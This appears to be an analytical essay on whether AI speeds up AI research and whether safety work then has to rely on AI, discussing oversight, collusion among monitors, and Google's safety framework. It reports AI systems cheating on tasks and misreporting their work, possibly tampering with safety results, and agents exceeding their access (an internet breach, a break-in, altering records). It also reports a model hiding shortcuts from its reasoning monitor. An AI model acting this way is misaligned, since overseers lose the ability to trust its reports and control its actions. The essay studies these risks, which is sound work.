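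The gap between how fast developers felt and how fast they were is the first trial's lasting result, and a reason for caution about the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Anthropic has also said that its engineers each ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, a figure repeated in Techstrong's *Beyond Superintelligence* (2026). That figure measures the volume of code, and the staff's own estimate of their productivity gain was half as large. Engineers may be building more tools and running more experiments, but AI can also write long programs where a short one would do, and code takes so little effort to produce that people ask for things they would once have skipped.

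### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

The acceleration premise refers to scientific research in general, which Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined in a survey of 637 scientists. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved downstream over the previous two years, toward stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

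In a survey of scientists, 89 percent of those who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time verifying its output, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter. Most of them probably still save time overall, since spending a quarter of the saved time on verification leaves the other three-quarters. The survey may overstate how much scientists use AI, because the researchers recruited respondents through online panels, where frequent users of AI may be more common.

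Results are much harder to check in some fields than in others. A computer can verify a formal proof, but to confirm what a predicted protein does, a biologist has to make it and test it in a living system. AI research lies between the two. Its experiments run on computers, so agents can carry them out, and some at Google DeepMind already do. But if chips for experiments were the bottleneck, untested ideas would probably accumulate in an AI laboratory too.

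### From AI-written code to faster progress

These measurements concern four quantities that are easy to confuse: the share of code that AI writes, the time AI saves on a task, the overall speed of research, and the rate at which AI capabilities grow. A large increase in one can produce almost no increase in the next.

AI could write all of a laboratory's code without saving any time if engineers spent as long instructing and correcting it as they used to spend typing. Suppose instead that AI makes some part of a researcher's work eight times as fast, that the rest takes as long as before, and that checking uses up a quarter of the time saved. Suppose also that the number of chips stays the same, and that doubling both researchers and chips would double the rate of progress. If researchers account for a third of the response when research inputs grow, as Ho and Whitfill guessed, the results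 are as follows.

| Share of research work that AI makes eight times as fast | Speed of research work before checking | Speed after checking | Increase in the rate of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 8% |
| 60% | 2.1 times | 1.6 times | 18% |
| 90% | 4.7 times | 2.4 times | 35% |

In the first row, an eightfold gain on nearly a third of the work raises the rate of progress by 8 percent. On an index that normally gains 10 points a year, that would add less than one point in a year, far too little to notice among the differences between individual models. A slight increase in the difficulty of finding new ideas would cancel it. Google's figures are therefore about what one would expect if AI had transformed coding but not the rest of research.

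The table also shows that research speeds up more with each further share of tasks AI takes over, because the slow tasks that remain hold back everything else. Going from 30 to 60 percent of tasks automated adds less speed than going from 60 to 90 percent. The figures in the last column would also be larger if researchers could make up for scarce chips more easily than Ho and Whitfill assumed. A laboratory could see little effect for years and then a big one once AI could handle the last few kinds of work, so the absence of acceleration in 2026 is only weak evidence against the premise.

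Better data would give earlier warning that AI is speeding up AI research. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics. They argue that existing evidence comes mainly from benchmarks, most of which test software engineering and leave out work such as choosing which ideas to pursue. They want companies to run evaluations and randomized comparisons of people working with and without AI, which would measure the time saved on tasks. They also suggest tracking how many researchers a company employs, how it divides its computing power, and what share of its research spending goes to capital, which should rise if AI is replacing researchers.

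Each of these metrics can mislead on its own. Headcount might fall because a company is short of money, for example, and staff surveys have the weakness METR's trial exposed. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore recommend combining the metrics, and suggest that governments collect the commercially sensitive ones in confidence, perhaps publishing only industry totals. They also propose recording how researchers divide their time, using tracking software that outside groups could build. This would show which parts of the job AI has taken over, and so how far down the table a laboratory has moved.

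## Whether faster AI progress calls for AI-assisted safety research

Even if the acceleration premise is true, Google DeepMind's conclusion about safety needs further support. The argument from one to the other has five steps:

1. If AI research accelerates, developers will have little calendar time to notice new dangers and respond.
2. Safety research by people alone would fall behind.
3. AI can speed up safety research about as much as it speeds up capabilities research.
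4. People can trust or check the safety research that AI systems do.
5. Developers should therefore use AI for safety research.

If AI could accelerate AI development, it follows fairly directly that safety research needs to be faster too. It is less certain that AI can speed up that research enough, and least certain that people could rely on the results.

### How little time acceleration would leave

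Suppose a laboratory now takes 12 months to develop each generation of models, and each generation improves capability by about the same amount. If capabilities research becomes ten times faster, a new generation arrives every 1.2 months. The amount of safety research done on each generation then depends on how much faster safety research has become.

| Speed of safety research compared with today | Safety research per generation, in months of work at today's pace | Share of today's amount |
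|---|---|---|
| 1 (people alone) | 1.2 | 10% |
| 3 | 3.6 | 30% |
| 10 | 12 | 100% |

Even if safety researchers achieved a remarkable threefold speed-up, each generation of AI systems would still get less than a third of the attention it gets now.

Hiring could not close a gap of this size for long. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies now employ thousands. After full automation, efficiency gains at the current pace would multiply the automated workforce by 100 within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

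The time pressure on safety researchers could be milder than the table suggests. Large training runs can take three months or more, so a laboratory could not produce a new generation every 1.2 months unless it trained models more efficiently or kept improving the same one after its initial training. Chan and colleagues do not know how much either method can shorten the time between generations. Safety researchers also do not have to start again with each model. Shah and colleagues chose methods they expect to work across many capabilities, such as monitoring and access controls. A laboratory that can reuse most of its protections needs less new research per generation. Reuse helps least when a model gains an ability nobody planned for, which is the danger that worries Google DeepMind most.

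Human decisions are harder to speed up. Suppose that a year's safety work includes one month in which people weigh the evidence and decide what to do, and that AI makes the other 11 months' work ten times as fast. The whole process then takes 2.1 months, but a new generation of AI arrives every 1.2 months. A laboratory could remove the delay by letting AI systems make the decisions, but people would then have less control as the stakes rose. Chan and colleagues warn that people who take less part in AI research could lose the opportunity and the expertise to find and fix problems.

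### Whether both kinds of research would speed up equally

Shah and colleagues expect AI to speed up capabilities and safety research at similar rates in the near term because the two share some tasks. For example, an AI agent that can program experiments for a capabilities team can also do it for a safety team. This argument does not cover the tasks that the two kinds of research don't share.

Capabilities research may gain more than safety research, partly because its results are easier to measure. Chan and colleagues list clear measures of success among the reasons AI research may be automated before most other work. An agent can change a training method, see whether the model scores higher, and keep the change if it does. Safety researchers often have no such score, because a model that behaves well in every test may be safe or may have learned what the tests reward.

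There are also reasons why safety research might gain more. If a shortage of chips for large experiments holds back capabilities research, extra automated researchers will help most in work that needs few chips, which includes some safety research. Shah and colleagues leave applying formal methods to AI out of their main plan because it would take a long time to produce useful results. Automated researchers could shorten that time, and a computer can check their proofs, although a proof about an AI system is only as reliable as its assumptions about that system.

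AI-assisted safety research can shorten only the research part of a response to AI risks, so protection could lag even if safety research advanced as fast as AI. In computer security, attackers and defenders both work mostly with software, so Chan and colleagues think that defenders could keep pace. In biology, AI could speed up vaccine design, but people would still have to manufacture, distribute and administer the vaccines.

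### What AI systems have done in safety research

Chan and colleagues cite an April 2026 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in which AI systems working autonomously found better solutions to at least one safety problem than human experts had. One of Wen's co-authors, Jan Leike, had also worked on OpenAI's 2022 plan to automate alignment research.

The problem was weak-to-strong supervision, in which researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's judgments and try to get it to perform as well as it can despite the weaker model's mistakes. This stands in for a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves. The problem suits automation unusually well because researchers can withhold the correct answers during training and use them afterward to score the result. The study is therefore good evidence that AI can do safety research when someone has defined success precisely,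 but weaker evidence about problems where the main difficulty is finding the right measure.

Other results suggest that AI systems have broader research skills. They can sometimes predict better than experts which research ideas will succeed, and one automated system produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

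Chan and colleagues also report that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. This behavior does more damage in safety research than in capabilities research, because a false claim that a model is safe may go unnoticed until the model does harm, whereas researchers will usually discover that a new training method doesn't work when they train a model with it.

### Whether people could rely on the results

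Some uses of AI in safety research require more trust than others. If an agent assembles a dataset, a researcher can inspect a sample, and if it programs an experiment, a colleague can rerun the experiment. The case for using AI for such tasks is strong even if AI research never accelerates. Google DeepMind's long-term plan requires much more trust because it relies on bootstrapping, in which each generation of aligned systems does most of the work of aligning the next.

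Containing a misaligned model would not be enough to make its safety research reliable, because monitoring and access controls cannot make it look hard for flaws or report everything it finds. A contained model could do mediocre safety research without breaking any rule, and its successor would inherit the problems it missed or ignored.

Deliberate sabotage is a further risk. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic listed tampering with experimental results as one of the actions that could begin a loss of control. Such tampering is hard to detect in novel research because nobody knows in advance what the result should be.

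Errors could also build up from one generation to the next. With a new generation every 1.2 months, a laboratory would go through ten in a year. If each handover had a 95 percent chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that all ten succeeded would be about 60 percent. Google DeepMind hopes the odds will improve, because aligned systems should be better than people at aligning their successors. But the odds could also get worse, since each generation would be harder for people to check.

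The company's main approach to the checking problem is amplified oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. In one version, two copies of a model each try to show a human judge the flaws in the other's answers. If one copy hides a subtle mistake, the other has an incentive to expose it.

An obvious objection to having AI systems oversee one another is that they may not be trustworthy. If a model is misaligned, a copy that monitors it may be too, and the two might do better by covering for each other. Shah and colleagues accept that an AI monitor could choose not to report another system's bad behavior, and they say any argument for a system's safety must hold even if the monitors collude. They think an overseer has enough advantages to supervise a moderately stronger system, though perhaps not a superintelligence.

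The answer therefore depends on approximate continuity, because the oversight works only if each generation is close enough to the last. The forum essay *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans* strongly agreed with the acceleration premise but called the continuity assumption "scary as all hell".

An incident at OpenAI in 2026 makes collusion harder to dismiss. According to Chan and colleagues, the company gave about 1,200 internal agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents set up a makeshift message board, gained unauthorized access to the internet, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of what they had done. Separate agents cooperated outside their instructions and interfered with evidence that an overseer would need. The incident did not test AI judges, however, because nobody had asked the agents to supervise each other.

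### Google's evidence from Gemini 4 Argon

One way to catch a model that cheats is to read the reasoning it writes before it acts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how easily a developer can spoil this evidence. During one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61 percent less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model's behavior had improved far more than it had.

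Shah and colleagues warned in 2025 that training a model against its monitor could teach it to hide bad behavior. Google later did this by accident, but had time to find the mistake. If AI progress had been ten times faster, a laboratory might have used the affected model to help build the next one before finding the mistake.

More reassuringly, Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in Google's tests designed to tempt it, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. This is useful evidence about the present model, but a model could have behaved well only because it recognized the tests. A model that does not interfere with monitoring could still do careless or biased safety research, so bootstrapping would also require evidence about the quality of the research.

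### Slowing the acceleration

In its argument, Google DeepMind takes the speed of capabilities research as given and asks how safety research can match it. But the amount of safety research each generation of AI receives depends on the ratio between the two speeds, so a laboratory or a government could also increase it by slowing capabilities research. If safety research runs at three times today's speed and capabilities research at ten times, each generation receives 30 percent as much safety research as it does today. Slowing capabilities research to five times today's speed raises that to 60 percent, and slowing it to three times restores the full amount.

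Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare for this ahead of time, because an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal policymaking. They suggest that policymakers consider requiring adequate safety measures before a company continues to develop or deploy automated AI research, or limiting how much capabilities can increase within a given period. Governments could also monitor data centers that run such research and prepare ways to pause particular projects. To support international agreements on the pace of progress, they would need tools to verify that others were complying.

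Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also argued for controlling the pace of AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2* proposes five elements of AI legislation and describes steps Anthropic had already taken on its own.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that slowing down would delay medical cures and other benefits, and that a government could abuse its powers by holding back every company except a favored one. Shah and colleagues write that restraint by careful developers may achieve little if a careless one races ahead, and they leave the governance needed to prevent this outside their paper. A company cannot set the pace of the whole industry, but it can speed up its own safety work without anyone else's agreement, which helps explain why its technical plan relies on faster safety research.

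Slowing AI development and using AI for safety research work better together. Safety researchers can do more with an extra month if AI has made them three times as productive, and the extra time lets people check what the AI systems have produced. Slowing down also provides some protection if AI-assisted safety research turns out to be unreliable. If a government required companies to monitor their automated research, AI would probably have to do much of the monitoring, because people could not read everything that millions of automated researchers wrote.

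Chan and colleagues also suggest using tax incentives, prizes or grants of computing power to steer AI labor toward safety. This could increase safety research per generation without directly limiting capabilities research.

### How Google watches for acceleration

Any of these responses would work better with early warning. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) sets two critical capability levels for AI research, thresholds at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions.

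A model reaches the acceleration level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate. Google then recommends security level 3, on a scale based on one from the research organization RAND. This may include measures to stop anyone from accessing the model's weights on their own. A model reaches the automation level when it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost. Google then recommends security level 4, which further isolates the weights and strengthens protection for data centers, because a thief with enough chips could use such a model to develop far more powerful ones.

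At either level, Google also requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. A governance body must approve the safety case before the company releases the model or uses it internally in high-risk ways. Further development can continue without this approval if the company judges the model's security to be adequate. Google does not commit at either level to slow its research or assign more AI labor to safety, so the framework does not implement the 2025 paper's conclusion.

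The acceleration level is also a late signal, because a model reaches it only after progress has sped up. Google does not say how large a "substantial" acceleration is. To get earlier warning, the company sets alert thresholds below its critical levels. It can also use evidence about its own research, since it does not expect outsiders to put significantly more effort into automating AI research than it does.

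Google used this kind of evidence to assess Gemini 4 Argon. It found that research had not significantly accelerated from end to end and that people were still involved in the work. These findings imply that Argon had reached neither level, but they do not show how close it was.

Google commits to a full capability assessment before a new model's first external release, apart from some low-risk releases, and says it may run tests more often if progress speeds up. A feedback loop would run on models inside the company, and several of them could be built and replaced before the next release, so the extra tests would need to be routine by the time such a loop was running.
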